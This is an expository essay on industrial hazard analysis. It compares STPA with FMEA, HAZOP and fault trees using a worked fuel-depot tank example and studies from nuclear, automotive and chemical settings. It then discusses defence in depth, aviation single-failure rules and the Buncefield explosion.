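The second row is the pressure surge that an FMEA team could easily leave out. STPA analysts also need to know that such surges happen, but they have to consider when closing the valve would be dangerous, which is a more direct prompt than asking how a valve can fail.

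The context has to describe the true state of the system, such as "when the tank is nearly full". "When the controller has the wrong level" would be a mistake, because a wrong level is a possible cause of the unsafe action, and causes are considered in the next step.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types "provably complete" because a controller either gives a command or does not, and a command it gives has a start and perhaps an end. A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction counts as the second type. But Thomas mentions in his 2013 dissertation, *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, that "applied too long" was missing from early uses of STPA. It joined the list in 2011, after a more systematic procedure revealed unsafe actions that nobody had found before. Like HAZOP's guide words, even a complete set of types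 only prompts the analysts, who must still think of the contexts.

STPA also treats safeguards differently from the FMEA of the tank. The FMEA accepted each failure of a single shutoff because the other would prevent a spill. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to keep an unsafe control action on the list even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may not work in that situation. Analysts therefore need to explain separately how the controller could fail to close the inlet and how the trip could fail to close the second valve.

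### Why would the controller leave the inlet open?

The last step is to find loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe control action could come about. Analysts must also consider how a correct command could have no effect. For "the controller does not close the inlet when the tank is nearly full", they would work back around the control loop:

- **Controller.** It has lost power, or a programmer set its closing point for a taller tank, or a technician has switched it to manual.
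- **Process model.** The level it holds in memory is lower than the true level.
- **Feedback.** The level signal is wrong, late or missing.

Two further parts of the loop matter when the controller does give the command:

- **Control path.** A wire is broken, or the valve's motor responds too slowly.
- **Controlled process.** The valve shuts, but liquid still enters through a pipe from a neighbouring tank.

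Leveson and Thomas give four reasons why a process model might be wrong. The controller may receive incorrect information, misinterpret or ignore correct information, or not receive it in time, or the design may never have provided the information it needs. The analysts then have to explain how that could happen given the true state of the system, in this case how signal A could be low when the tank is nearly full.

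At this point analysts add the sensors to the diagram. Some possible causes, such as a blocked port or a loss of power, are familiar from FMEA. But the handbook's list also includes sensors that measure the wrong condition and sensors that "report correct but misleading information". In its example, an aircraft skids along a runway with its wheels locked, and the wheel-speed sensor correctly shows zero although the aircraft is still moving.

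To check for this at the tank, the analysts need to establish what sensor A measures, which is pressure. The displayed level is therefore

displayed level = true level × (actual density ÷ calibrated density).

The controller acts at a displayed 90%, so it acts too late to prevent an overflow if the liquid is more than 10% lighter than the calibration liquid. Analyzing the trip in the same way gives the same equation, because sensor B also measures pressure. The trip acts at a displayed 95%, so it is too late if the liquid is more than 5% lighter.

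The equation also shows that the backup stops working before the controller does. Suppose a delivery is 7% lighter than the design liquid. The controller closes the inlet at a true level of 96.8% (90 ÷ 0.93), and the delivery looks normal. But if the controller had failed, the trip would not have acted until the true level reached 102.2%. The depot could take such deliveries for years without noticing that it had no working backup.

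The analysts can require the trip to use a level signal that does not depend on the liquid's density, such as one from a radar gauge, which measures the distance down to the surface. Strictly, the controller needs such a signal too, because Leveson and Thomas want engineers to prevent each unsafe control action whatever the safeguards. But by the fault tree's figures, if the engineers also replaced sensor A after replacing sensor B, the true risk would fall only from 1.1 spills in 10,000 fills to 1. Two radar gauges might also share a new weakness, since thick foam can disturb both. Keeping one pressure sensor and adding one radar gauge would probably be better.

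The depot office can accept a delivery of liquid that is too light, because the delivery note gives the product's name but not its density. Until the depot fits the new gauge, the office could ask for the density and refuse any liquid more than 5% less dense than the design liquid.

STPA does not guarantee that a real team would find the problem. Somebody still has to know or look up what the sensors measure, and a hurried analyst could write "sensor A fails" and move on. Leveson and Thomas warn that listing single factors in this way turns the analysis back into something like FMEA. But STPA analysts are already discussing the instruments when they need to know what the sensors measure, whereas the HAZOP team had to make that connection from a discussion of chemistry.

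### One entry for many causes

STPA works backwards from a hazard to its causes, whereas FMEA starts with a failure and traces its effects. Leveson and Thomas call the forward search "hopeless for complex systems", because far more things can go wrong than can lead to a hazard. Analysts working backwards reach a general statement about a function before any particular cause, such as "the controller's process model has the level too low when the tank is nearly full".

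Like the FMEA entry "sensor A reads low", the STPA entry covers many causes, including warm (and so less dense) liquid and causes that nobody at the depot has thought of. The engineers had tied the FMEA entry to one component and dismissed it because of the trip, but they still have to prevent what the STPA entry describes.

How much this helps depends on what the engineers do with the entry. If they write down five causes and deal with each, they have made another list, and their argument again depends on that list being complete. They can instead address the entry directly, for example by requiring the depot to detect any large error in the displayed level during a fill.

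Suppose the tank holds 50,000 litres and starts empty, and the lorry's meter shows that 20,000 litres have left the lorry. The displayed level should be 40%. With the lighter liquid it would be 32%, and with a blocked port it might not have moved. Comparing the displayed level with the lorry's meter would reveal either error, even if nobody knew the cause. The engineers must still assume that the lorry's meter is right, but that is a smaller claim than saying they have accounted for every possible cause of a low reading.

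### Enumerating the contexts

The hardest part of the third step is thinking of the contexts. Thomas considered the way analysts did this too ad hoc, and proposed generating the contexts systematically. He defines an unsafe control action formally as a combination of four elements,

(SC, T, CA, Co),

where SC is the source controller, T is the type, CA is the control action and Co is the context. There are only two types, "provided" and "not provided". The context is a set of conditions, each of which assigns a value to a different variable, such as "level = nearly full". The combination counts as unsafe only if it can cause one of the listed hazards.

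Analysts either include timing in the context or record it in extra columns for actions that come too early or too late. Including it in the context can make a vague statement more useful. In one of Thomas's examples, a robotic arm on a space station captures an arriving vehicle "too early". He rewrites this as capturing the vehicle while its thrusters are on, which gives engineers something definite to prevent.

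The analysts generate the contexts by listing the possible values of each variable that matters to the hazards and writing down every combination. A computer can do this part. The analysts then judge whether giving or withholding the command would be hazardous in each context. Thomas describes this as trimming, because the generated list already contains every unsafe control action that the chosen variables can express, and people only have to remove the harmless combinations.

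Three variables with two values each give eight contexts for closing the tank's inlet. In the table of these contexts, the valve always shuts abruptly, and a stopped pump might start again.

| Level | Arriving liquid | Pump | Hazardous to close? | Hazardous not to close? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has room | Compatible | Stopped | No | No |
| Has room | Compatible | Running | Yes (H-3) | No |
| Has room | Reacts with contents | Stopped | No | Yes (H-2) |
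| Has room | Reacts with contents | Running | Yes (H-3) | Yes (H-2) |
| Nearly full | Compatible | Stopped | No | Yes (H-1) |
| Nearly full | Compatible | Running | Yes (H-3) | Yes (H-1) |
| Nearly full | Reacts with contents | Stopped | No | Yes (H-1, H-2) |
| Nearly full | Reacts with contents | Running | Yes (H-3) | Yes (H-1, H-2) |

The table shows two problems besides the overflow. Thomas notes that a controller's process model must include at least the variables in its hazardous contexts. The level controller has no information about whether the arriving liquid reacts with the contents, so either it needs that information or another controller must take over that responsibility.

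The second problem is a conflict. Let R(Co) mean that the controller must close the inlet in context Co. Safety then requires that

- if closing is hazardous in Co, R(Co) is false; and
- if not closing is hazardous in Co, R(Co) is true.

In three of the eight contexts, closing the valve and not closing it are both hazardous, so no rule for the controller can avoid both hazards. The engineers have to change the design, perhaps by fitting a valve that shuts slowly or letting the controller stop the lorry's pump first.

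Thomas found a more serious conflict of this kind in a nuclear power plant. A valve on the main steam line can isolate a steam generator, and it should close if a tube inside the generator ruptures or either of two pipes leaks. But closing the valve also reduces the cooling of the reactor, so other systems have to compensate. Four variables (the tube, the two pipes and the other cooling systems) with two values each gave 16 contexts. In the seven that combined a leak or rupture with inadequate cooling from the other systems, closing the valve and leaving it open were both hazardous.

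After consulting nuclear engineers and regulators, Thomas concluded that earlier safety analyses might not have examined these seven cases for this valve. Existing designs did not account for the other cooling systems and might close the valve automatically after any rupture. He suggested leaving it open if only the tube had ruptured and closing it in the other six cases, but wanted experts to review both suggestions.

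The number of contexts grows quickly (ten variables with two values each give 1,024), but the analysts cannot overlook any combination of the variables they have chosen. For the tank, they don't need density as a variable. The context describes the true level, so a tank nearly full of a light liquid belongs in the "nearly full" rows, whatever the sensors show. The table therefore includes the overflow even if nobody has thought of a lighter liquid.

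The choice of variables is not protected in this way. Thomas acknowledges that the method relies on its users to identify the relevant variables and values. If nobody at the depot had thought of liquids that react with each other, the table would have four rows instead of eight but would still list every combination of level and pump.

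## Does STPA find more, and what does it miss itself?

STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, report in their handbook that in every comparison with fault trees, HAZOP and other older methods, STPA found all the causal scenarios the older methods did and many more, at a much lower cost. But in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson writes that very few comparisons with HAZOP have been scientific, and that they often compared expert HAZOP teams with people new to STPA.

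### A fertilizer plant and a hydrogen fire

Leveson considers a 2022 study by Kamran Jamal and colleagues the most scientific comparison of STPA with HAZOP. Thomas appears to be one of its authors, so the study is not independent of STPA's developers. It examines a fertilizer plant's carbon dioxide removal system, which is run by both automatic controllers and human operators.

An experienced HAZOP team analysed the system before it went into operation. The team recommended 436 actions, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The plant later had a hydrogen fire. The supply of seal gas should have shut off when another unit, the methanator, tripped, but the design did not require this and the HAZOP team had not noticed.

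An STPA team then analysed the same system without knowing about the fire. It was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, spent less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It could ask questions, but the answers could draw only on material from before the plant started up. Both teams found physical problems such as blocked valves, but only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the incident and the corrections that followed. Leveson adds that the HAZOP did not adequately cover missing logic in controllers, conflicting commands, or common causes that defeat redundancy. The depot's lighter liquid is one such common cause.

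The study is good evidence that STPA can add something to a careful HAZOP. It is much weaker evidence that STPA is the better method, because the incidents came from plants that had already used HAZOP. Suppose that 100 different incidents could happen at a plant, and that HAZOP and STPA would each find 70 of them, independently of each other. The plant carries out a HAZOP and prevents the 70 incidents it finds. STPA would find 21 of the remaining 30 and HAZOP found none of them, so STPA looks better even though the methods are equally good. If the plant had started with STPA, HAZOP would have had the same advantage. A fair test would also need incidents from plants that used STPA first.

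The order of the analyses matters in another well-known case, which Kim describes in slides on STPA. The US missile defence system had already been through standard hazard analyses when two people spent three months applying STPA to it. They found so many flaws that fixing them delayed deployment by six months. A second search with almost any method would probably have found something, but enough flaws to cause a six-month delay is a lot to find after the standard analyses.

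### Two trials on nuclear control systems

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) tried six analysis methods on digital control systems for nuclear power plants. Its staff and Thomas described the work to an advisory subcommittee of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The transcript is the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013).

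One trial concerned an emergency pump that pushes water into a reactor. A steam turbine drives the pump, and a controller sets the turbine's speed by adjusting the governor valve. The controller starts only when it receives an "enable" signal from a switch on another valve, which admits the steam. At a real plant, this signal arrived too late and the turbine tripped before the controller took control, although no component had failed. The plant later bypassed the switch so that the controller would start at once.

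*Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries* (Thomas, 2018) calls the trial a blind test of STPA. The analysts identified a command to open the governor valve further as hazardous when the turbine was already too fast, then looked for reasons why the controller might give it. The slides list 14 reasons, including an enable signal that comes too late because of the switch. Bruce Geddes, who presented the trial for EPRI, told the subcommittee it was "very compelling" that STPA had found the cause from the conceptual design alone, whereas the plant found it only after the event.

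The result is impressive, but the people judging the analysis already knew the answer. Geddes recalled that they told Thomas to stop when he reached the right cause. Engineers at a new plant would not know which of the 14 causes would matter, so they would have to deal with all of them, along with the causes of every other hazardous command. John Stetkar, a member of the subcommittee, also pointed out that designers of diesel generators had bypassed this kind of control function 50 years earlier because they knew about the danger. A reviewer with that experience might have found the flaw by any method.

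The older methods did better in a trial on the pumps that supply cooling water to a plant's condenser. The design had a lot of redundancy, but a fault tree showed, to the analysts' surprise, that losing certain pairs of control components could leave too few pumps for full power. A HAZOP then showed how one fault could disable two communication modules together through the backplane, the circuit board that connects them.

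Something very similar had happened at a real plant. Technicians removing a failed module dropped a screw, which short-circuited the backplane and disabled a second module. Half of the control system lost contact with the other half, valves closed, and the plant shut down. The FMEA had missed the backplane, although Geddes said its analysts had been doing such work for 30 years. The EPRI team had turned to HAZOP partly to see whether it would find this event, so its success did not come from a blind test either.

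Stetkar noticed a gap even in the worked example. One table did not consider that the valves of idle pumps might open when they should stay shut, which would divert water from the running pumps. The analyst responsible believed that the full fault tree included this, but could not explain why the table did not. Another member, Dennis Bley, said that the table had only three main components, so readers would expect it to list all their failure modes.

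EPRI advised engineers to combine methods and did not name one as the best. For example, they could use a fault tree to find which equipment matters to the plant and STPA to look for flaws in the software that controls it. Bley warned against giving these tasks to separate groups, because somebody has to understand how all the pieces fit together.

### Why 256 combinations are not seven times as many hazards

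Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories later developed a method for EPRI that combines STPA with fault trees. *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis* (Williams and Clark, 2019) gives an example from an imaginary nuclear plant, where the top event is the loss of the main water supply to both steam generators. An ordinary fault tree had 36 cut sets, the combinations of faults that cause the top event. Adding STPA's hazardous control actions to the tree raised the number to 256.

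These consisted of 36 combinations of hardware failures only, 120 that mixed hardware failures with hazardous control actions, and 100 of control actions only. The figures are exactly what we would expect if each steam generator's supply had six possible hardware failures and STPA added ten control actions:

- hardware only: 6 × 6 = 36
- mixed: 6 × 10 + 10 × 6 = 120
- control actions only: 10 × 10 = 100

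If so, the number of combinations grew sevenfold while the entries on each side grew less than threefold, from 6 to 16. A count of cut sets therefore greatly exaggerates how much more the analysts found. The additions may still be valuable, since the original tree contained no combinations that involved only control actions. The count also doesn't show how much risk the ordinary tree omitted, because Williams and Clark did not assign probabilities to the combinations.

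### FMEA and STPA on the same car

In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2017), Sulaman, Beer and colleagues compared the two methods on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. The researchers, from universities in Sweden and Austria and a consulting firm, did not develop STPA. One of them applied STPA and another FMEA. Both counted what they called hazards, although many of their entries are causes in the sense used here.

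STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. STPA found several ways the car might brake unnecessarily that FMEA missed, but it missed failures in switching between automatic and manual braking, poor operating system performance, and an attacker posing as a sensor, all of which FMEA found. It is surprising that STPA missed the switching failures, because it is supposed to be good at finding problems between people and automation. Kim reports that STPA found everything in a fault tree that Japan's space agency had made for an unmanned spacecraft, but the handbook's claim about every comparison is too strong, given what STPA missed in the car study.

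The overlap depends on how one counts. The study's diagram shows 13 shared hazards, which leaves nine found only by STPA. But the table that matches the two lists shows 11 STPA hazards as missing from the FMEA. The counts differ because two of STPA's broader hazards each match two narrower FMEA hazards.

Some of the matching is also debatable. STPA's list includes incorrect input from the object detection system, and FMEA's includes erroneous radar and cameras, which are parts of that system. The study treats each as something that only one method found, but they look like the same problem. Merging them changes the result again:

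| Way of counting | STPA only | FMEA only | Both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study's diagram | 9 | 8 | 13 | 30 |
| The study's matching table | 11 | 8 | 11 | 30 |
| The same table with the radar and camera entries merged | 10 | 7 | 12 | 29 |

These counts don't clearly favor either method, but they all suggest that both lists were incomplete, since the capture-recapture formula gives an estimate of five to eight more hazards that neither method found.

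Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the two methods gave similar results, although STPA described causes in more detail, particularly delayed or missing communication. The study has the weaknesses Leveson complains about. The system was deliberately simple, and the STPA analyst had at most five years of experience in the field, while the FMEA analyst had about 20. With one person per method, we can't separate the effect of the method from that of the person. FMEA may have found the switching failures that STPA missed because of who the analysts were.

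Together, the studies make it likely that STPA finds flaws in control logic and in interactions that experienced teams overlook with other methods. They do not show that STPA makes those methods unnecessary, and they give no reliable figure for how many more hazards it finds. The most favourable results come from studies in which STPA's developers took part. This is partly because they know the method best, but it is also a reason for more tests by other people.

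### Where STPA closes its own list

In *Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis of space launch vehicles*, Rising and Leveson (2018) object that fault tree analysis assumes the tree is complete. STPA depends on similar assumptions at several points.

The first is the choice of losses. Leveson and Thomas leave this to the stakeholders, who may include managers, regulators and customers, and ask them to record any losses they deliberately exclude. At the depot, the chosen losses were injury and the escape of toxic liquid. A delivery of the wrong product that only spoils the stock causes neither, so STPA would not cover it unless somebody named spoiled stock as a loss. The HAZOP team found contamination easily because HAZOP starts from deviations instead of an agreed list of losses. Excluding spoiled stock may be reasonable, but people who were not asked, such as the depot's customers, might disagree.

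The analysts also decide where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas advise them to include the parts that the designers have some control over. This is practical, but designers can be wrong about what they control, and two organizations can each assume that a part belongs to the other's system.

STPA can also miss a hazard when the control structure is incomplete. Suppose that a maintenance crew once connected the depot's tank to its neighbour with a pipe and a hand valve, and nobody added them to the drawings. Analysts who work from the drawings will leave out the pipe, the valve and anyone who might open it. If somebody opens the valve just after a normal delivery, both shutoff valves have closed and the 50,000-litre tank is 90% full, with room for another 5,000 litres. If liquid arrives at 200 litres a minute, the tank overflows after 25 minutes. Both sensors correctly show the level rising,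 but the controller and the trip can't stop the flow because the valves they control are already closed.

The hazard was on the list, since H-1 covers any way a full tank can receive liquid, but one of its causes is missing. STPA's four types of unsafe control action don't help find it, because they apply only to commands on the diagram, and "open the hand valve" is not there. If the analysts use a table with eight contexts, leaving out this command removes 16 judgements, eight about giving it and eight about withholding it, and the table still looks complete.

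The last step of STPA offers another chance, because analysts ask how liquid could still enter after the inlet valve has shut. Somebody may suggest an extra pipe, but they will have to look at the tank to find out whether it exists. NRC staff had a milder form of this problem when they tried STPA on a reactor design. The documents were long but lacked key information. For example, the staff presumed that operators would pause to make certain checks before increasing power, but had not yet found the checks or the reasons for them in the documents.

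Analysts with a correct control structure can still choose too few variables to describe the contexts. An STPA team that shared the belief at Moerdijk that ethylbenzene was inert would have had little reason to include "catalyst pellets dry" as a condition. It could still have done better than the earlier studies by looking for causes of a runaway reaction before dismissing that hazard, but somebody would first have had to list it.

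Even when a table contains the right combination, a person can wrongly reject it. In the emergency pump trial, one row had the turbine too slow and the water flow too high. Geddes told the subcommittee that he had objected that this could not happen, and Thomas had replied that valves leak and equipment breaks. Knowing how a system normally behaves can lead an expert to delete the abnormal cases the method has generated.

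Long tables make such mistakes more likely. Stetkar expected analysts to lose interest long before the end. Thomas replied that one nuclear engineer had worked through about 200 rows in two days and enjoyed it. Thomas also said that logical simplification could greatly shorten such tables. It reduced the pump's table to about seven rows. Stetkar answered that some of the differences removed this way might matter.

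Writing the scenarios depends even more on the analyst. Geddes said it takes more judgement and experience than finding the hazardous commands. The handbook lists categories to consider, such as delayed feedback or a faulty process model, but the analyst still has to identify the particular switch or pipe that causes the trouble.

### An incomplete example in a textbook

A dispute in 2010 shows how hard it is to complete a hazard analysis, even for a textbook example. Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined an example in a book by Leveson using formal analysis, which applies mathematical logic to a precise model. He found that the example's hazard analysis was incomplete. In October he raised this on a mailing list for safety specialists, under the heading "software hazard analysis not useful?", and in November he gave a talk called *How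 to Prevent Disasters*. Jan Sanders then analysed the same example by another method and found features that Jackson had also missed.

This account comes from *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?* (Ladkin, 2016), a message to a later mailing list. Ladkin has an interest in the story, because Sanders used Ontological Hazard Analysis, a method Ladkin promotes. The message does not identify the example or the method Leveson had applied to it, so the episode is not direct evidence against STPA. It does show that a formal analysis can expose omissions in an informal one and still be incomplete, since Jackson's analysis could cover only what his model contained.

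### Complete relative to what?

Ladkin nevertheless disagrees with people who say completeness is impossible. He thinks analysts should aim for relative completeness, which means stating an objective criterion and showing that they have found every hazard that meets it. He thinks they should then try to describe what the criterion doesn't cover.

In Ontological Hazard Analysis, analysts first list the objects in a system, their properties and the relations between them. This list, called an ontology, provides the vocabulary for describing hazards, and the analysis is complete when it has identified every hazard that the vocabulary can express. Ladkin writes that with "a bit of luck and a lot of rigor", analysts can list all these hazards and show that they have done so.

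A very small vocabulary for the tank might describe four things: whether the tank is full, whether the inlet valve is open, whether the second valve is open, and whether the lorry's pump is running. With two values each, these give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 states. The tank can receive liquid from the lorry only if both valves are open, so H-1 applies when the tank is full and both valves are open. It applies whether the pump is running or stopped, since a stopped pump can start again, so two of the 16 states are hazardous. The analysts have then judged every state that this vocabulary can describe.

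Now add the hand valve on the forgotten pipe, and assume that liquid will flow in whenever it is open. There are 32 states, and ten of them are hazardous:

| State of the full tank | Hazardous states without the hand valve | Hazardous states with the hand valve |
|---|---|---|
| Inlet and second valve both open | 2 | 4 |
| At least one of them closed | 0 | 6 |

The first analysis classed six states of the full tank as free of H-1, but each of them is hazardous if the hand valve is open. The enumeration was correct and complete for the objects it named. The analysis wrongly assumed that no other objects existed, which is Reiter's domain closure assumption. A more rigorous search of the 16 states would not have revealed this mistake.

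Relative completeness is still worth having. If the depot later has an overflow with the tank full, both valves open and the pump running, the analysts can't say that they never considered it. The reviewer's task is also much easier. She can compare the vocabulary with the tank and look for what is missing, perhaps by following every pipe that enters it, instead of trying to think of any hazard at all. But a vocabulary can also be too coarse. "Full" and "not full" can't describe a level that is rising too quickly for a valve to close in time, and checking the pipes won't reveal that problem.

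STPA's strongest claims to completeness are also best understood as relative to the control diagram. When Bley remarked that STPA's types of unsafe control action resembled HAZOP's guide words, Thomas answered that they came from control theory and that no unsafe action could fall outside them. His claim about coverage is plausible for the actions on the diagram, but it does not show that the diagram contains every action.

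Leveson and Thomas claim more broadly that "no causes are omitted" from STAMP, the accident model behind STPA. The model includes failures, faulty software, human decisions, management and regulation, so it may well be able to represent every cause. But a team using it can still fail to think of one, just as a HAZOP team can miss a deviation even though the guide word "other than" covers every deviation. Leveson and Thomas go too far in claiming that including software and operators ensures that an analysis covers all potential causes. The STPA of the collision system included software but still missed the failures in switching between automatic and manual braking.

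Elsewhere the handbook makes a more modest claim, that analysts will revise their hazard list as they go. It also claims that STPA can find, early in development, some "unknown unknowns" that engineers previously discovered only in operation. The emergency pump and fertilizer plant cases support that claim. But the forgotten pipe would probably remain unknown until somebody walked round the tank or opened the valve.

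## Can a system be protected against causes nobody has listed?

STPA would probably miss the forgotten pipe between the depot's tanks because no drawing shows it. The depot's operators could still protect against the pipe by limiting the damage an overflow can do, instead of trying to prevent every cause of overflow. This is conservative coverage, and several industries have turned it into working rules.

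### Keeping less of the material

In 1977 Trevor Kletz, the safety engineer who named HAZOP, gave a lecture called "What you don't have, can't leak". Kletz argued that designers should first try to remove a danger, and use alarms, valves and procedures only for what they cannot remove. Engineers now call this inherently safer design. They can choose a less dangerous substance, keep less of it, handle it under milder conditions, or simplify the plant. Alfred Nobel did something similar in 1867 when he made dynamite by absorbing nitroglycerine in an inert material, which made it safer to handle.

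These measures cover unlisted causes because the material itself limits the harm. If the depot could switch to a harmless liquid, an overflow would poison nobody, whether it came from a stuck valve, a light delivery or the forgotten pipe.

If the depot needs this particular liquid, it could store less of it. The tank holds 50,000 litres. If a lorry brings 30,000, making the tank and lorries a fifth of the size would reduce the most that one accident could release from 80,000 litres to 16,000. But the depot would need five times as many deliveries, and would have five times as many overflows if each delivery were as likely to cause one as before. The change is worthwhile if only a large spill can reach the neighbours, but not if any spill can kill the driver.

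Chemical engineers have developed equipment that does the same work with much less material inside it, often to save money, so smaller stocks don't always cost more.

### A wall around the tank

The depot can also leave the tank as it is and build a wall around it, which engineers call a bund. The wall has to hold 80,000 litres, which is the tank's contents plus one delivery. If it encloses 100 square metres of free floor, it needs to be 80 centimetres high. The wall contains the liquid whether the tank overflows because of a lighter product or a broken sensor, or splits open.

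The wall would even contain a spill caused by the forgotten pipe, which its designers did not know about. After a normal delivery, the tank contains 45,000 litres and has room for 5,000 more. If somebody opens the hand valve and a full neighbouring tank of the same size drains into it through the pipe, 45,000 litres overflow. The wall can hold that amount with room to spare.

But if the neighbouring tank held 200,000 litres, 195,000 would run over the top and the wall would fail. Ten centimetres of rainwater behind the wall also takes up 10,000 litres of its capacity. If the hose bursts, the lorry's load spills outside the wall unless the loading bay drains into the same space.

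The engineers therefore still have to claim that they have accounted for all the liquid that can arrive and everywhere it can go, but they can check much of that claim by following pipes and measuring tanks.

The wall does not stop vapour, so if the toxic liquid evaporates quickly, it could poison people downwind even if the wall contains every litre of the spill.

### Aircraft that must survive any single failure

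The harm from a plane crash can't be contained, so aircraft designers limit the number of failures that can cause one. *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a US Federal Aviation Administration rule, requires that a failure condition that could kill several people be extremely improbable and not result from a single failure. The agency's accompanying guidance, *AC 25.1309-1B*, sets "extremely improbable" at around one in a billion per flight hour.

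Even if a manufacturer calculates that a bolt will break only once in a trillion hours, it normally still has to show that the aircraft can land safely without the bolt, because designers must assume that any single part will fail "regardless of its probability". The FAA makes a few exceptions, for instance when it agrees that a failure is so physically implausible that nobody should ever expect it.

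The rule covers unlisted causes of the broken bolt, such as a bad batch of steel or a mechanic's mistake, because the designers start from the break rather than its cause. An FMEA can do this too, and the FMEA of the tank found no single component failure that caused a spill. But the FAA defines a single failure more broadly, counting several failures as one unless the designers can show they are independent. The FAA refused a manufacturer's request for a narrower definition because it wants designers to treat a failure that affects several parts at once as one failure.

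The depot's engineers multiplied 1/100 by 1/100 because they knew of no reason why both pressure sensors should read low together. Under the FAA's definition, they would have needed evidence that no shared cause could make both read low, which would have been difficult because the sensors shared a calibration.

But the definition doesn't remove the need for lists. To show that two parts are independent, engineers usually go through possible shared causes, such as heat, loss of power and bad maintenance, and they can leave one out. The word "failure" is also a problem. For the FAA, a part has failed when it no longer functions as intended. The depot's sensors measured pressure as their makers intended, so an engineer could argue that the lighter liquid involves no failure. The FAA relies mainly on a separate process called development assurance to catch errors in requirements and design.

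The FAA also lets designers assume that a hidden failure has already happened. At the depot, this would mean treating the emergency trip as broken at the start of every fill. If the valves and electronics are left out, the fault tree would then predict a spill in 1 of every 100 fills instead of 1 in 10,000. The true figure is 11 in 10,000, so the cautious estimate is still an upper bound, even though nobody has thought of the light liquid. This holds as long as such a liquid arrives in fewer than about 1 in 100 fills.

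Under FAA rules, no single failure in the brake system may more than double an aircraft's stopping distance. The FAA considers this safe enough without an analysis of the circumstances, which it says are too varied for anyone to determine the outcome or frequency. Much like the depot's wall, the brake rule limits how bad the result can be.

### Defence in depth at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers layer several protections, an approach they call defence in depth. *How the NRC Uses a Defense-in-Depth Approach Today to Protect the Public* (Drouin, 2016) traces the idea to the trench warfare of the First World War, when armies held multiple lines of defence. Reactor designers adopted it in the 1950s. In 1967 Clifford Beck, a US regulator, described three lines for a reactor. Good design, construction and operation should prevent accidents, safety systems should stop mishaps from growing, and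 a last group of systems should contain radioactive material.

The containment is a strong sealed structure around a nuclear reactor. Designers size it for the pressure of a severe accident they choose in advance, so it can hold the release whatever started the accident. US regulations require a containment however unlikely people think it is that the plant will need one.

*The Role of Defense in Depth in a Risk-Informed Regulatory System* (1999), by the NRC's expert advisory panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, describes two schools of thought about such requirements. The structuralist school asks of every layer, "What if this barrier or safety feature fails?", and puts another layer behind it. The rationalist school sees the layers as compensation for whatever is uncertain or missing in a risk analysis. On that view, engineers should do the analysis first and then decide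 how much extra protection its weaknesses call for.

If a new reactor had an extremely low calculated risk of a large release, a structuralist would still build a containment, but a rationalist might not. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards acknowledges that a plant could conceivably meet the limit on large releases without one. The objection to leaving it out is that the calculated risk omits accidents nobody has thought of, and a containment might stop some of them.

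Rationalists can answer that a plant should also have to meet a limit on uncertainty, and that designers should add protection until it does. The committee proposed this but recognised that analysts can calculate only part of the uncertainty, so it suggested making the limit on that part strict enough to leave room for the rest. As with NASA's margins for unknown risks, somebody would have to choose the limit without knowing what the analysis had left out.

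The rationalists had good reasons to complain about the older approach. The committee reported that regulators had made "seemingly arbitrary appeals" to defence in depth to avoid sensible changes, and that the approach had sometimes led to "excessive regulatory burden". Engineers thinking layer by layer had also missed some significant accidents, which they identified only when they began to analyse the risk of the whole plant. In one, reactor coolant escapes through a connected low-pressure system outside the containment. A stronger containment would not help, because the coolant bypasses it.

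The two approaches can work together, as they did for smoke. Fire risk analyses at the time left out the damage smoke can do to equipment, so the committee was prepared to require smoke barriers without any calculation. That is a reasonable way to deal with a known omission. A containment can also help with an unknown omission, because people can build it without first noticing the gap in the analysis.

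A paper attached to the committee's letter proposed a compromise. Regulators would keep requiring a balance between preventing accidents and limiting their effects, but use risk analysis to settle the details. It predicted that the rationalist view would eventually prevail, once analyses could deal with most of what mattered.

Both schools accept that incomplete analyses are a reason for defence in depth, and a later NRC review lists "inadequacies, incompleteness, and omissions of risk analyses" among the reasons people have given for it. But the schools disagree about whether analysts can judge their own omissions well enough to say that a layer is unnecessary. Core melts have happened about four times as often as the Reactor Safety Study predicted, which favours the structuralists, at least for a layer as important as the containment.

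### The explosion at Buncefield

A real overflow much like the depot's happened at the Buncefield fuel depot, north-west of London, where petrol began flowing into Tank 912 on the evening of 10 December 2005. Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty filling controls* (2006) gives the sequence. From about 3 am the level gauge showed no change, although the tank was still filling. By about 5.20 am the tank was full, and petrol ran over the top as fast as the pipeline delivered it, at 550 cubic metres an hour. A separate high-level switch, which the official report *Buncefield* describes, did not stop the flow either.

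The tank stood inside a bund, but the petrol quickly formed a rich vapour as it fell through the air, and a cloud spread beyond its wall. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Initial Report* concludes that this cloud probably caused the main explosion. The blast damaged homes and businesses nearby, and according to Kytomaa, Ponchaut and Ibarreta (2009) the fire lasted almost four days.

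Any competent analyst would have listed an overfilled petrol tank and a fire as hazards at the Buncefield fuel depot. But the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Explosion Mechanism Advisory Group report* says that no major hazard assessment of the depot would have anticipated the force of the explosion.

Specialists had a physical reason for expecting something milder. A burning gas cloud produces hot gas, which expands. Inside a building, the walls hold it back and the pressure rises. In the open, the pressure rises little unless the flame travels very fast. Large experiments had shown that a flame can reach such speeds in dense pipework, because the pipes stir up the gas, the stirred gas burns faster, and the faster flame stirs up more gas. Buncefield had little such pipework, and some of the places with high pressures had none.

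In August 2007 the advisory group still could not find one sequence of events that explained all the damage. It suggested that trees and undergrowth along a lane, which few analysts would think to list as hazards at a fuel depot, might have sped up the flame as pipework does.

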